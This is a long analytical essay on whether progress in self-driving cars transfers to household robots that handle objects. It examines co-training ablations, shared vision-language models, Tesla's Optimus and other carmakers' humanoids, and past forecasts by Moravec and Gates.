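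Training on one domain alone didn't improve performance in the other. Robot data left the driving score almost unchanged, while driving data lowered the robot average by 3.2 points and the affordance score by 12.4. Driving data gave the model little practice at pointing to handles and empty spaces, so it probably forgot some of that skill, as networks often do when they are trained only on new tasks. Driving data are no substitute for practice on robot tasks, but they don't necessarily harm a model that is still getting that practice, since the losses disappeared when Xiaomi mixed the two kinds of data.

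Spatial understanding was the exception, rising by one point after training on driving alone. The change is too small to rely on, but it is consistent with Yang's results, in which the arm improved more at reaching the object than at gripping it.

### Mixing and staging

The mixed model gives the fairest measure of transfer because the ablation also includes a specialist for each domain to compare it with. Each specialist happened to score 57.4 on its own tests.

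transfer from driving to robot tests = 59.2 − 57.4 = +1.8

transfer from robot data to driving tests = 55.2 − 57.4 = −2.2

Driving data slightly improved results on the robot tests, and robot data slightly hurt driving. More than half of the improvement on the robot tests came from the three planning benchmarks, where the score rose by 5.9 points. The score for affordance, the skill closest to handling objects, rose by 0.7 points. Xiaomi gives one result for each model and doesn't show how much the scores would vary if it repeated the training, so either difference could be due to chance.

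The mixed model may also have had less training in each domain than the specialists did. According to the report, Xiaomi kept the amount of training text approximately equal, which could mean that the mixed model's total across all domains matched each specialist's total. If so, the true benefit of driving data could be somewhat larger than 1.8 points, and the loss in driving could reflect less driving training instead of interference.

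Xiaomi's claim that the domains reinforce each other rests mainly on the staged model, which beat both specialists by about six points. Its training had four stages:

1. General data and robot data.
2. The same data with driving added.
3. Worked examples that show the reasoning behind an answer, added to the earlier data.
4. Trial-and-error practice, with rewards for correct answers.

The specialists and the mixed model did not go through the last two training stages. The fourth stage alone could have raised the robot scores, since one of its rewards was for placing a point inside the correct region of an image, which several affordance benchmarks test. To isolate the effect of driving data, Xiaomi would have to train a robot specialist through all four stages without any driving data and compare it with the full model, but the ablation includes no such specialist. The six-point lead shows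 that the full training process works, but driving data may have contributed very little to that lead.

Other developers have found that the two kinds of data interfere. Gong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Brain-0*, also built one model for driving, drones and household robots, and say that training on all the data at once produces conflicting gradients. They first trained a model on spatial questions, then trained separate copies for driving and for drones. They merged the copies' weights, adjusting each layer to keep its output close to what each copy would have produced, and only then trained the merged model on robot data. They report that this worked better than mixing the data or training on one domain after another.

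They also note that driving and flying mostly require understanding a space and planning a route through it, while handling objects also requires fine control of movement.

### Pointing to a handle is easier than lifting the pan

None of the scores in Xiaomi's ablation come from a robot handling objects. A typical affordance question shows a photograph of a kitchen and asks where to grasp a spoon. The model replies with the coordinates of a point, and the answer is correct if the point lies inside a region that a person has marked. The model doesn't have to choose the gripper's angle, plan a path around a pan in front of the spoon, or notice if the spoon slips.

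Xiaomi's manipulation demonstrations have the same limit. In one, the model has to find the third orange from the left in the top row and choose a place for it between the oranges in the bottom row. It marks both places correctly, which takes counting and an understanding of "between". The report shows the answers as dots on photographs and gives no success rates for a robot picking up the orange. Xiaomi lists models that output robot actions as future work.

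A robot needs to know where the handle is, so better pointing could lead to better grasping if a separate controller handled the movement. But Xiaomi's ablation doesn't establish how well pointing scores predict what a robot can do, which is a question about VLMs in general. For forecasting household robots, a 0.7-point improvement in pointing is weak evidence compared with even a small number of real grasps.

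### The experiment that seems to be missing

Yang's 2024 experiment added road-driving data to a robot arm's training and tested how well the arm handled real objects. A non-exhaustive search of work published in 2026 found no newer experiment that did both, though a company that makes both cars and robots could have run one privately. In their large 2026 study of co-training, Lin and colleagues tested five kinds of extra training data for robot arms, but not driving data.

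Some recent work, like NaviBridge, tests transfer in the opposite direction, towards driving. *ME-VLM* (2026) adapts a household-robot model to answer questions about driving, and reports an average score of 70.2 on five benchmarks. For *π-Drive*, a Stanford student project, Barbosa, Kim and Music retrained a manipulation VLA to drive.

The missing experiment would need little robot time. Researchers would need about 700 attempts with each policy, rather than Yang's 100, to reliably distinguish a 71% success rate from a 64% one. At two minutes an attempt, that is about 23 hours per policy. They would also need to train each policy more than once, because two runs on the same data can produce policies of different quality.

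The choice of comparisons would matter just as much. One policy would train on arm data alone and another on arm data plus road video. A third would replace the road video with the same amount of indoor navigation data, to show whether road video offers anything that data from a cheap wheeled robot doesn't. A fourth would replace the road video with extra arm demonstrations. Carmakers already have huge amounts of road video, so they might find it worth using even if an hour of it helped an arm far less than an hour of arm data.

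## How much do both domains owe to the same general-purpose models?

Developers in both driving and household robotics now start from shared general-purpose models trained on internet images, text and video. These models may be one common cause of progress in the two fields, although it is not clear that a better shared model produces a better machine.

### From answering questions to moving

RT-2, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, was an early robot policy built from a VLM. A VLM writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. RT-2 converted robot movements into tokens too, so it could produce a movement the way it produced a sentence (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, *VLM4VLA*, 2026). Many later VLAs, including π0.7, use a separate module to produce movements.

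Driving models now use the same recipe. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the company's Alpamayo models use a VLM that receives video from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, then writes a short explanation of what the car should do. A second module turns the VLM's internal summary into a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. It represents the path as acceleration and curvature, which correspond roughly to the pedals and the steering wheel. GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's model for humanoids, has the same two parts, but its second module outputs motor commands for the robot.

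### Which of NVIDIA's models are related?

| Model | Machine | VLM it starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | Car | Cosmos-Reason |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Car | Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion parameters |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Car | Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner, 32 billion parameters |
| GR00T N1.6 | Humanoid | Eagle |
| GR00T N1.7 | Humanoid | Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion parameters |

Alpamayo 1.5 and GR00T N1.7 both use Cosmos-Reason2, which NVIDIA made by further training Qwen3-VL, a VLM from Alibaba. NVIDIA's model cards list the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL as the base for the larger version of Cosmos-Reason2 and the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL as the base for the smaller version.

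The two sizes have separate weights, so nothing Alpamayo learns about roads transfers to the humanoid. But the two sizes probably share much of their training data and methods, and a better VLM from Alibaba could improve both machines.

NVIDIA has not always built its two lines of models on the same base. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026) notes that Cosmos-Reason2 replaced the Eagle model in N1.6. Alpamayo then switched to a newer VLM, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. The two lines could share a base again with the newer Cosmos 3 family, which NVIDIA offers to developers of both robot arms and self-driving cars.

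A shared base model also can't explain much of the history of driverless cars, because Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, long before vision-language models existed. Even Alpamayo runs in data centres, where developers use it to train the smaller models that go into cars.

### What general data does for a robot arm

A robot policy performs much better when it starts from a pretrained vision-language model (VLM). Zhang and colleagues tested this in Calvin, a simulator in which a robot arm attempts five tasks in a row. A policy that started from a three-billion-parameter Qwen VLM completed 3.86 tasks on average. The same network completed 1.38 when it started from random weights and trained on the same robot data. In another simulator, SimplerEnv, starting from random weights reduced the success rate from 48% to 16%.

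At the Toyota Research Institute, Lin and colleagues tested which extra training data helps a policy that already has a VLM. They compared 89 policies in about 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones. They added the extra data alongside the robot's own demonstrations in a single phase, in a first phase before a second phase with only those demonstrations, or in both phases of two-phase training.

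| Extra data | Effect on unfamiliar tasks and conditions |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers about images | Better |
| Written descriptions of the robot's own recordings | Better |
| Recordings from other robots | Better, especially when used only in the first phase |
| Videos of people, described in words | Better |
| Videos of people, converted into movement codes | Better only when robot data were scarce |
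| The robot's own movements, converted into codes | No significant benefit |

None of the extra data made a statistically significant difference on familiar tasks, but recordings from other robots helped with tasks the robot had not practised and with changes in lighting, textures and camera position. This fits earlier results from RT-X and Gemini Robotics, in which other robots' data helped most where a robot's own data was lacking.

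The three most useful kinds of data all paired images with words. Driving models can learn from such data too, which supports the common-cause explanation. However, the unfamiliar tasks partly tested understanding. The robot had to put the red food in a container in one task and tell fruit from vegetables in another. A robot could improve on these tasks without getting better at moving.

There is some evidence that its movements improved as well. Lin's team combined all the useful data in one model, then fine-tuned it on three long tasks with 200 demonstrations of each. On average, the model completed 90.2% of a task. It consistently performed precise steps, such as fitting a cap on a bottle or gripping a transparent cup, at which policies trained without the extra data often failed. But the combined model had also learned from other robots' recordings, so this improvement may have had little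 to do with images and text.

### Learning from videos of people

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence treated people as another kind of robot. People wearing cameras recorded 14 hours of household tasks, and software tracked their hands in three dimensions. The researchers treated the position of the palm and two fingers as the position of a gripper. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts of human video and recordings of a robot doing the most similar task.

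Each test included something that appeared in the human video but not in the matching robot data.

| Test | What was new | Score without human video | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two scores are success rates, and the others give partial credit. Each policy made only 20 to 40 attempts per test, so the exact gains are uncertain, but all four went in the same direction. Human video was nearly as useful as a similar amount of new data from the robot itself on the egg and dresser tasks, but clearly less useful on the table-clearing task.

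The benefit of human video depended on how varied the model's earlier robot training was. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with models that had trained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the combinations of scene and task in their data for the target robots. Human video didn't help the 0% model, which was just a VLM, or the 25% model. The gains were clear at 75% and above, and grew when the earlier training also included other kinds of robot.

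This is a problem for a simple version of the common-cause explanation. A carmaker and a robot maker could start with the same VLM, but the robot maker would still need broad robot data before it could learn much from videos of people.

It is also hard to judge from video how far a hand is open when it holds something, so the policy learned when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone.

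NVIDIA has since used far more human video to train GR00T 2, which Docca announced in November in *Practice Makes Precise* (2026). GR00T 2 predicts future camera images as well as actions, so it can learn from video that contains no robot commands. It trained on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, according to 易 (2026) in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* ("NVIDIA's summer, a winter for robot-model companies?"). As the amount of human video grew, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%. On 50 tasks new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% after five.

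NaviBridge, the navigation model for cars, drones and ground robots, also started from a model that predicts video. Both domains may therefore come to share video models as well as VLMs. But first-person video of people using their hands is probably much more useful to a kitchen robot than to a car, so a large increase in such video could speed up progress in manipulation without helping driving much.

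### Does a better VLM make a better robot?

Zhang and colleagues turned nine VLMs into robot policies by adding the same small module to each and training them all on the same robot data. They compared each policy's performance with its VLM's scores on tests such as answering questions about images. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose together in a straight line, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. The last column below gives a standard 95% interval calculated for nine models.

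| Simulator | Correlation between VLM score and robot performance | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Calvin | 0.839 | 0.39 to 0.97 |
| SimplerEnv | −0.358 | −0.83 to 0.40 |
| Libero | −0.194 | −0.76 to 0.54 |

Better VLMs controlled robots better in the Calvin simulator, but not in the other two. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate positive relationship in those two.

The high correlation in Calvin is also weaker evidence than it looks. Much of it probably comes from the gap between six Qwen models and three others (two versions of Google's PaliGemma, and Microsoft's Kosmos-2). The researchers estimated those three models' general ability from a few specialised tests, then lowered the estimates because the models had not taken the full set. Among the four Qwen3-VL models, the smallest did best in Calvin, completing 4.14 tasks on average, against 4.08 for one with 30 billion parameters.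 The two-billion-parameter Qwen model behind GR00T N1.7 also controlled a robot better than the eight-billion-parameter one behind Alpamayo 1.5 in two of the three simulators.

Teaching a VLM skills that seem useful for robots didn't help either. Zhang's team tried seven kinds of extra training, and none improved the robot's performance. Training the VLM to point to places in images raised its pointing score by about 20%, but the robot built on it completed an average of 3.78 tasks, down from 3.86. MiMo-Embodied's better scores for pointing to handles may therefore not make a robot better at grasping them.

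Lin's team got a more encouraging result by combining some of the same pointing data with other questions about space. Their robots improved on unfamiliar tasks, and the policy trained on all the useful data did better on both VLM tests and robot tasks than the one trained only on robot data. They describe this pattern but don't give a correlation coefficient. The result also doesn't show that the better VLM scores caused the better control, since the added data could have improved both separately.

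Differences between the starting models may explain some of the disagreement. Zhang's team used Qwen2.5-VL, a strong general model, while Lin's used a version of PaliGemma 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions and so had more room to improve. In Lin's experiment, training on robot data alone destroyed the VLM's ability to produce language, so some of the benefit of the extra data may have come from preserving abilities the VLM already had.

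Upgrades to commercial models rarely settle the question because companies change several things at once. For example, NVIDIA reports that GR00T N1.7 outperformed N1.6, but it changed both the VLM and the training data.

The same problem affects comparisons between driving models. Between Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA made the VLM four times larger, used 44% more driving video and added cameras. The score on a test of questions about driving scenes rose from 74.2 to 79.2, but the average error of the best of six predicted paths fell only from 0.916 to 0.911 metres. The score for driving in a simulator rose from 1.37 to 1.50, with overlapping margins of error. Together, these changes improved the model's answers more clearly than its driving.

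The strongest evidence that general ability can carry over into control comes from models much larger than those in *VLM4VLA*. 易 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a set of tasks for two-armed robots, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on another benchmark, RoboLab-120. But GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per decision, while a fast version of GR00T 2 takes about an eighth of a second. An 18-second delay is acceptable before a robot picks up a plate from a table, but too long if the plate is slipping from its grip. A car at 110 km/h would travel more than 560 metres in the time GPT-6 Astra took to make one decision.

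### Which abilities would improve together?

Suppose that a shared base accounts for some share of the variation in each domain's yearly progress, that a better base helps both, and that everything else affecting them is independent. Then, even if neither domain helps the other:

correlation = √(share in driving × share in manipulation)

As a made-up example, if the shared base accounted for half of the variation in driving and a fifth in manipulation, the correlation would be √0.1, or about 0.32. Progress in driving would then explain only a tenth of the variation in manipulation, so a link can be real and still be of limited use for prediction.

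How much both domains owe to general-purpose models probably differs by ability. These models can already help with interpreting unusual scenes and planning what to do. On NVIDIA's test of reasoning about unfamiliar driving situations, the general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, compared with 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super. NVIDIA also reports that an earlier Alpamayo model that wrote out its reasoning planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult situations than a version that predicted only paths. Lin's robots, by contrast, gained nothing from writing out intermediate steps before acting. The researchers suggest that the tasks' goals were so clear and immediate that the robots had little to work out.

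Precise placement seems to depend less on the VLM. In SimplerEnv, all six policies built on Qwen models scored zero at stacking one cube on another, whether the VLM had 2 billion or 30 billion parameters. The same policies picked up an aubergine in at least 79% of attempts. The policy built on Kosmos-2, the smallest model in the study, stacked the cubes 29% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to how VLMs process images. When they froze a VLM's vision component, so that robot training couldn't change it, success in SimplerEnv fell from 48% to 24%. Freezing the part that represents words made almost no difference. In another test, they first trained the vision component to help predict movements in real robot recordings, then froze it, and success rose from 28% to 46%. A component trained to answer questions about a cup may discard details that a robot needs to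 pick it up, such as the exact angle of the handle.

The robots in these experiments had no touch sensors, and their grip force wasn't measured, so the results provide only indirect evidence about force. They suggest that a VLM that helps cars interpret unusual scenes will probably also help household robots recognise unfamiliar objects and follow instructions. There is much less reason to expect the same VLM to make a robot better at fitting a lid on a jar.

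## What happened when car companies built humanoid robots?

Tesla, XPeng, Xiaomi and Mobileye all work on both driving systems and humanoid robots. If experience with driving makes it easier to build a robot that handles objects, these companies should have an advantage over rivals that have never built a driving system. Comparing the two groups is a rough natural experiment, because researchers did not choose which companies had the experience. It mainly tests method transfer, since a company can move engineers, chips, simulators and factories from cars to robots without using any driving data. Most of the evidence comes from Tesla, which explained early on what it planned to reuse and has set a series of public deadlines.

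### What Tesla planned to reuse

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced the robot, code-named Optimus, at the company's AI Day in August 2021. Musk argued that Tesla's cars were already robots on wheels, with networks that could recognise the world and navigate through it, so "it kind of makes sense to put that onto a humanoid form". Between them, Musk and Tesla's engineers said the robot would take several things from the cars:

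- the Full Self-Driving (FSD) computer and a set of eight cameras
- the neural networks that interpret camera images and plan a route
- Dojo, a supercomputer that Tesla was building to train networks on video
- the simulator in which Tesla tested its driving software
- Tesla's experience with sensors, batteries and motors, and with manufacturing in large numbers

Of the items on the list, only the networks could provide learned transfer, and only if Optimus used weights or data from driving. The others are method transfer. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk shows off a robot that can ‘raise the roof.’* (2022) cites Musk's earlier claim that a robot with the cars' driving systems would eventually be able to go to a shop and buy the groceries on a list.

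Musk also told the 2021 audience that useful humanoids were hard to build because robots couldn't get around the world without line-by-line instructions. Tesla's work on driving was well suited to that problem. But one of Musk's own examples, a robot picking up a bolt and attaching it to a car with a wrench, also requires a very good hand. Five years later, Musk agreed with a Tesla engineer that the hand was the main hardware problem, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

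### Deadlines and results

| Target | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 2022 | Met in September 2022 |
| On sale | 2023 at the earliest | Missed |
| 5,000 robots built | 2025 | Probably missed |
| Mass production | 2025 | Missed |
| First production line started | End of 2026 | Met by October 2026 |
| Deliveries to other companies | Around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Large-scale production | Around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

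The 2023 date comes from Fortune (2022). Hawkins (2026), in *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, considered it unlikely that Tesla had built the 5,000 robots Musk predicted for 2025. Longport, summarising Tesla's October 2025 earnings call, says the company had originally planned mass production for 2025. Sales were supposedly as little as six months away in mid-2022, but they were still about a year away in December 2026.

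Tesla now has a production line. In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that output had risen from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, summarizes the limits and problems described in the report. Tesla uses most of the robots for testing, training and data collection. Those working in its factories stay in supervised areas and follow programs written for specific tasks. The robots' hands are fragile, parts arrive misaligned on the line, and suppliers can't maintain quality at high volume. Tesla plans to sell a different version, which still has to pass stricter durability tests.

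易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* ("Optimus enters production, but Musk cools expectations for humanoids") that Tesla's own third-quarter results contain no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue. The Information's numbers are therefore the best available, though outsiders can't check them. If "several hundred" means about 400, Tesla was building robots at 2% of its eventual target of 20,000 a week.

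At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said large-scale production of Optimus could come around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) describes the expected product as a useful humanoid made at scale. A fast production line isn't enough to achieve that, because the robots must also be able to do useful work.

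### What carried over

| | From the cars | New for Optimus |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Team, general method, simulator | Balance and control of the hands |
| Data | Some shared training data, according to Tesla | Recordings of people, demonstrations, robots' own practice |
| Hardware | Chips and cameras | Hands, custom gears and most other parts |
| Manufacturing | Factory space, staff, experience | Supply chain |

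Tesla's driving team and its general method carried over most directly to Optimus, the company's humanoid robot. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of AI, said on the second-quarter earnings call that the people who wrote the driving software also work on Optimus (Tesla, 2026). Both projects use an end-to-end system, in which a single network turns camera images into controls, without separate programs for recognising objects, predicting their movements and planning a response.

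In a February talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) described the simulator, a network that receives video and a steering or pedal command, then generates what the car's eight cameras would show next. Tesla uses it to test whether new driving software would avoid a mistake that earlier software made. The same network can also generate the view from an Optimus walking through a building, or video of a robot opening a drawer.

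Elluswamy went further and called the driving network "a foundational neural network for robotics", trained on common data from all of Tesla's robots. This claim of learned transfer may be true, but the talk included no ablation that left out the driving data. The drawer video is also weak evidence, because Goldberg's objection about simulated friction applies to it.

The cars and robots also share hardware. Tesla designs its own AI chips, and Musk said on the same call that the next one, AI5, would go into Optimus first. The robot line occupies the part of Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, that used to make the Model S and Model X. Supply-chain sources cited by Liao (2026) in *Tesla's EV platform powers Optimus scale production edge* said Tesla converted it in 46 days. Tesla also moved workers and engineers from those two cars to the robot, and dozens more from the Model Y.

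### What Tesla had to build from scratch

A carmaker building a new electric car can buy ordinary wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers. Musk said Optimus had no such supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. The hand is especially difficult because its fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and its skin can't repair itself as human skin does. Musk wants to be sure the robot won't wear out after a month.

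Training data was also scarce. When an investor asked how Tesla collects data for Optimus, Elluswamy listed four sources, none of them driving: factory workers doing their jobs, demonstrations by a dedicated team, internet videos of people, and robots practising. Driving data could still be part of the underlying network's training, but Tesla evidently doesn't expect a robot to learn how to use its hands from it.

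Even moving from one Tesla car to another takes new data. The Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, runs the same driving software as the Model Y, and Tesla already had millions of other cars collecting data. But Musk said Tesla had to put steering wheels and pedals into some Cybercabs and drive them around to calibrate the software before it could put many on the road. If adapting the software to another car takes this much work, adapting it to a humanoid robot with hands should take far more.

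Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's cars, which customers pay for, can produce about 500 years of driving data a day. Optimus has no such fleet, so Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise in an "Optimus Academy". If they all worked around the clock, they would gain 27 to 55 years of experience a day and reach Goldberg's 100,000 years in five to ten years. That is fast compared with teleoperation, but robots with fragile hands won't work around the clock. They would also learn less from repeating a few factory jobs than from spending the same hours in thousands of different homes.

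### Hands and suppliers, or learning?

Tesla's missed deadlines are poor evidence that driving experience doesn't help, because a shortage of parts can delay a robot however good its software is. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest one limits production. Its joints use harmonic drives, compact gears that let a small motor move a limb precisely. In *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！* ("Tesla's robots to be delivered next year, with a target of a million a year"), 克雷西 (2026) reports from the December meeting that a million robots would need 14 million harmonic drives, about six times current world output. A year's world output would therefore be enough for only about 170,000 robots.

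Musk's forecasts for self-driving also tend to be too early. In January 2025, he planned to launch unsupervised driving in Austin by that June, according to Fortune (2025). The taxi service began with safety monitors in the cars, and Tesla's first fully unsupervised taxis appeared there around the end of the year. Because Tesla has been late with both robots and self-driving, the robot delays are weak evidence about whether its work on cars helped.

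The abilities of the existing robots are a fairer test, and here the evidence is worse for Tesla. By August 2026 it was building hundreds of robots a week, but they still couldn't handle general tasks. In October, Musk listed the robots' AI among the unsolved problems and said its architecture still needed work. Meanwhile, Tesla's taxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver by the end of September (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, "Tesla speeds up its break with the 'old story'; Musk responds on FSD entering China"). The same AI team was responsible for both the robots and the taxis, so neither weak management nor a lack of money for AI easily explains the difference.

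But the hardware and the learning are hard to separate. Tesla wants its robots to learn by practising, and it can't run a large academy until it has built enough robots with hands that last. At 400 robots a week, it would take about six months to build 10,000 and nearly a year to build 20,000. Delays at a gear supplier could therefore lead to poor generalisation later. Tesla partly chose this difficulty when it decided to match the human hand, since Physical Intelligence's robots washed a greasy pan and turned a key with simple grippers.

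Optimus is also only five years old. Tesla began selling its Full Self-Driving option in 2016 and took about nine more years to put an unsupervised taxi on the road, so Optimus isn't slow by comparison. But if Tesla's driving work had helped Optimus a lot, the robot should have progressed noticeably faster.

Tesla's manufacturing experience may matter more once robots are mass-produced. A laboratory that solves dexterity with 50 carefully maintained robots would still have to make thousands of cheap ones that don't break. According to 克雷西, Musk considers this 10 to 100 times harder than designing the prototype. A carmaker already knows how to manage suppliers, find defects and cut costs, so it may overtake the laboratory at that stage. This experience deserves some weight in a forecast of how many homes will have a robot in 2035, but much less in a forecast of when any robot will first be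 able to clean an unfamiliar kitchen.

### XPeng, Xiaomi and Mobileye

XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, has followed a plan much like Tesla's. In November 2025 it presented a new version of its humanoid, IRON, with three of the Turing chips it also designed for its cars. It aimed to start mass production by the end of 2026. The first jobs it planned for the robot included guiding visitors and helping shoppers. These jobs depend on walking and talking, where experience with navigation should help most, and avoid much of the difficulty of handling objects.

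In October 2026, Lambert judged that XPeng and Boston Dynamics were at least as far along as Tesla, and that both faced the same problems with hands, durability and AI. This is a journalist's opinion, since no common test has compared the companies. Boston Dynamics had also spent decades on walking robots before the carmaker Hyundai took control of it in 2021, so its ability came from robotics rather than carmaking.

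Xiaomi didn't follow the expected path from cars to humanoids either. It showed a humanoid called CyberOne in August 2022, more than a year before it delivered its first car. It was developing both at the same time, so we can't learn from Xiaomi what happens when a company masters driving first. Its best evidence of a link between driving and robot skills is the MiMo-Embodied study, in which driving data slightly improved answers to questions about robot tasks, but no robot handled an object.

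Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers, entered the field by agreeing in January 2026 to buy Mentee Robotics, an Israeli humanoid company, for about $900 million in cash and shares. Amnon Shashua, who runs Mobileye, had co-founded Mentee and was its chairman, so the purchase may reflect that connection as much as any technical need. That makes it weak evidence that decades of work on driving hadn't taught Mobileye how to build a humanoid. The purchase could eventually provide useful evidence, because Mentee built its robot before it had access to Mobileye's driving work. If Mentee's robots improved much faster after the purchase, something Mobileye contributed would be a likely cause, though that contribution could simply be money.

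### Companies that never built a driving system

Physical Intelligence and Generalist work on manipulation and have never built a driving system. Physical Intelligence started in 2024, three years after Tesla's AI Day. By February 2026, its model was running a laundry robot at a cleaning business mostly unaided. Generalist's GEN-1 is reliable at repetitive jobs. In his talk that February, Elluswamy gave no success rate for Optimus on any task, and in September Tesla's factory robots were still following task-specific programs.

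A company therefore doesn't need driving experience to make quick progress in manipulation. Tesla's driving experience also hasn't given it a visible lead, which counts against the 2021 idea that a car's AI was most of what a humanoid needed. If that idea were right, Tesla, with its millions of camera-equipped cars, should have been well ahead of a two-year-old start-up by 2026.

It is harder to say whether driving gave Tesla a small advantage. Physical Intelligence and Generalist chose an easier hardware problem, since their robots mostly don't walk or need human-like hands. They also had a head start, because their founders had already worked on robot learning for years. Tesla has to develop a body, a hand, a supply chain and an AI system together, and could be learning faster than we can tell from its products.

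If Optimus catches up, the cause could be Tesla's budget or factories rather than its experience with self-driving. Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, although only part of that went to robots. To isolate the value of driving experience, we would have to compare Tesla with a company that had the same money, factories and staff but had never worked on self-driving, and no such company exists.

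Four companies would be too few for a reliable comparison even if they published everything. They choose which demonstrations to release, and viewers often can't tell which tasks a robot learned and which were programmed. Musk said in October that many impressive humanoid videos show scripted routines, and promised to release a video within two months showing Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed. Such a video would show that Optimus can do those tasks at least once. Success rates for Optimus and for robots from companies that don't make cars, on tasks chosen by outsiders, would be much more informative.

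## Which past forecasts expected one robotics success to lead to another?

Long before Tesla announced Optimus, people argued that a machine that could find its way around would soon do housework. Several published their reasoning, some with dates, so we can check their forecasts.

In *Rise of the Robots*, a Scientific American essay published in 1999 and updated in 2008, Hans Moravec writes that computers in the 1950s did arithmetic so fast that experts expected robots to be cleaning floors and mowing lawns within a decade or two. He thought those experts were wrong mainly because their computers were far too weak, and he went on to make his own forecast.

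### Moravec's universal robots

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match a human brain by starting with the retina. The retina's image-processing cells detect edges or movement about 10 million times a second, and a program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than that layer of cells, so he estimated that matching all of it would take roughly 100 million MIPS. He then paired future robots with animals.

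| Generation | MIPS | Comparable animal | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | Lizard | Almost any simple chore that someone had programmed |
| 2 | 100,000 | Mouse | Improve through rewards and penalties |
| 3 | 5 million | Monkey | Rehearse tasks in a simulated world |
| 4 | 100 million | Human | Reason and generalise |

He expected the lizard perhaps by 2010 and the human by 2040.

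Moravec expected sales of each robot to pay for the next improvement. Seegrid, a company he had helped to found, had sold a dozen warehouse vehicles that learned a route by mapping it in three dimensions, and he wanted to shrink the system to fit a vacuum cleaner. He predicted that customers would then want a cleaner with arms for dusting and picking things up, followed by a bigger machine with better arms. His evidence that the field was moving fast included a Carnegie Mellon vehicle that crossed the US in 1995, driving itself more than 95% of the time, and the cars that had finished recent driving contests.

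By Moravec's own account, a few desktop machines had reached 50,000 MIPS by 2008, earlier than expected and more than twice what a lizard-like robot needed, but no universal robot followed. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) had also wrongly expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade to make reptile-like machines possible.

Moravec assumed that people would program the first generation of robots to do chores by hand-written instructions, and that learning would come in later generations. In practice, robots had to learn before they could do even simple chores in varied surroundings, because nobody could write down how to pick up a crumpled sock. Rewards and simulated rehearsal, which he expected in the later generations he compared to a mouse and a monkey, are now standard ways to train a robot to walk.

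He was right about the vacuum cleaner, though. By 2016, iRobot's latest Roomba used mapping software to remember where it had cleaned. His forecast therefore held from one kind of navigation to another, but it failed for arms. Roborock, a rival of iRobot, began selling a vacuum with an arm in May 2025 for $2,599. TechRadar's *Roborock Saros Z70 review* found the vacuum hard to recommend for its arm. According to BGR's *Roborock Saros Z70 Review*, the arm is slow, has a rated load of 300 grams and may fail to pick up a sock lying flat.

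### Bill Gates and the desert race

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle broke down after 7.4 miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course. In *A Robot in Every Home*, Gates (2007) took this improvement as a sign that researchers were solving robotics' hardest problems, including visual recognition and navigation. An illustration in the article showed a home PC connected to several household robots, one of which folded laundry.

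But most of the article is an analogy with personal computers. Gates observed that robot builders usually had to start from scratch because little of the code for one machine worked on another. Microsoft's BASIC language had solved a similar problem for early PCs, and he hoped the company's new robotics software would do the same for robots. This is a forecast of method transfer, based only loosely on driving.

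Gates's forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because he gave no date and said nobody could predict which uses would drive the industry. The dates in the article come from others, such as South Korea's information ministry, which hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013 but didn't. Laundry robots had reached commercial pilots by 2026, but shared programming tools weren't enough to get them there. Such tools make it easier to send a command to any gripper, but someone still has to work out which commands will fold a shirt.

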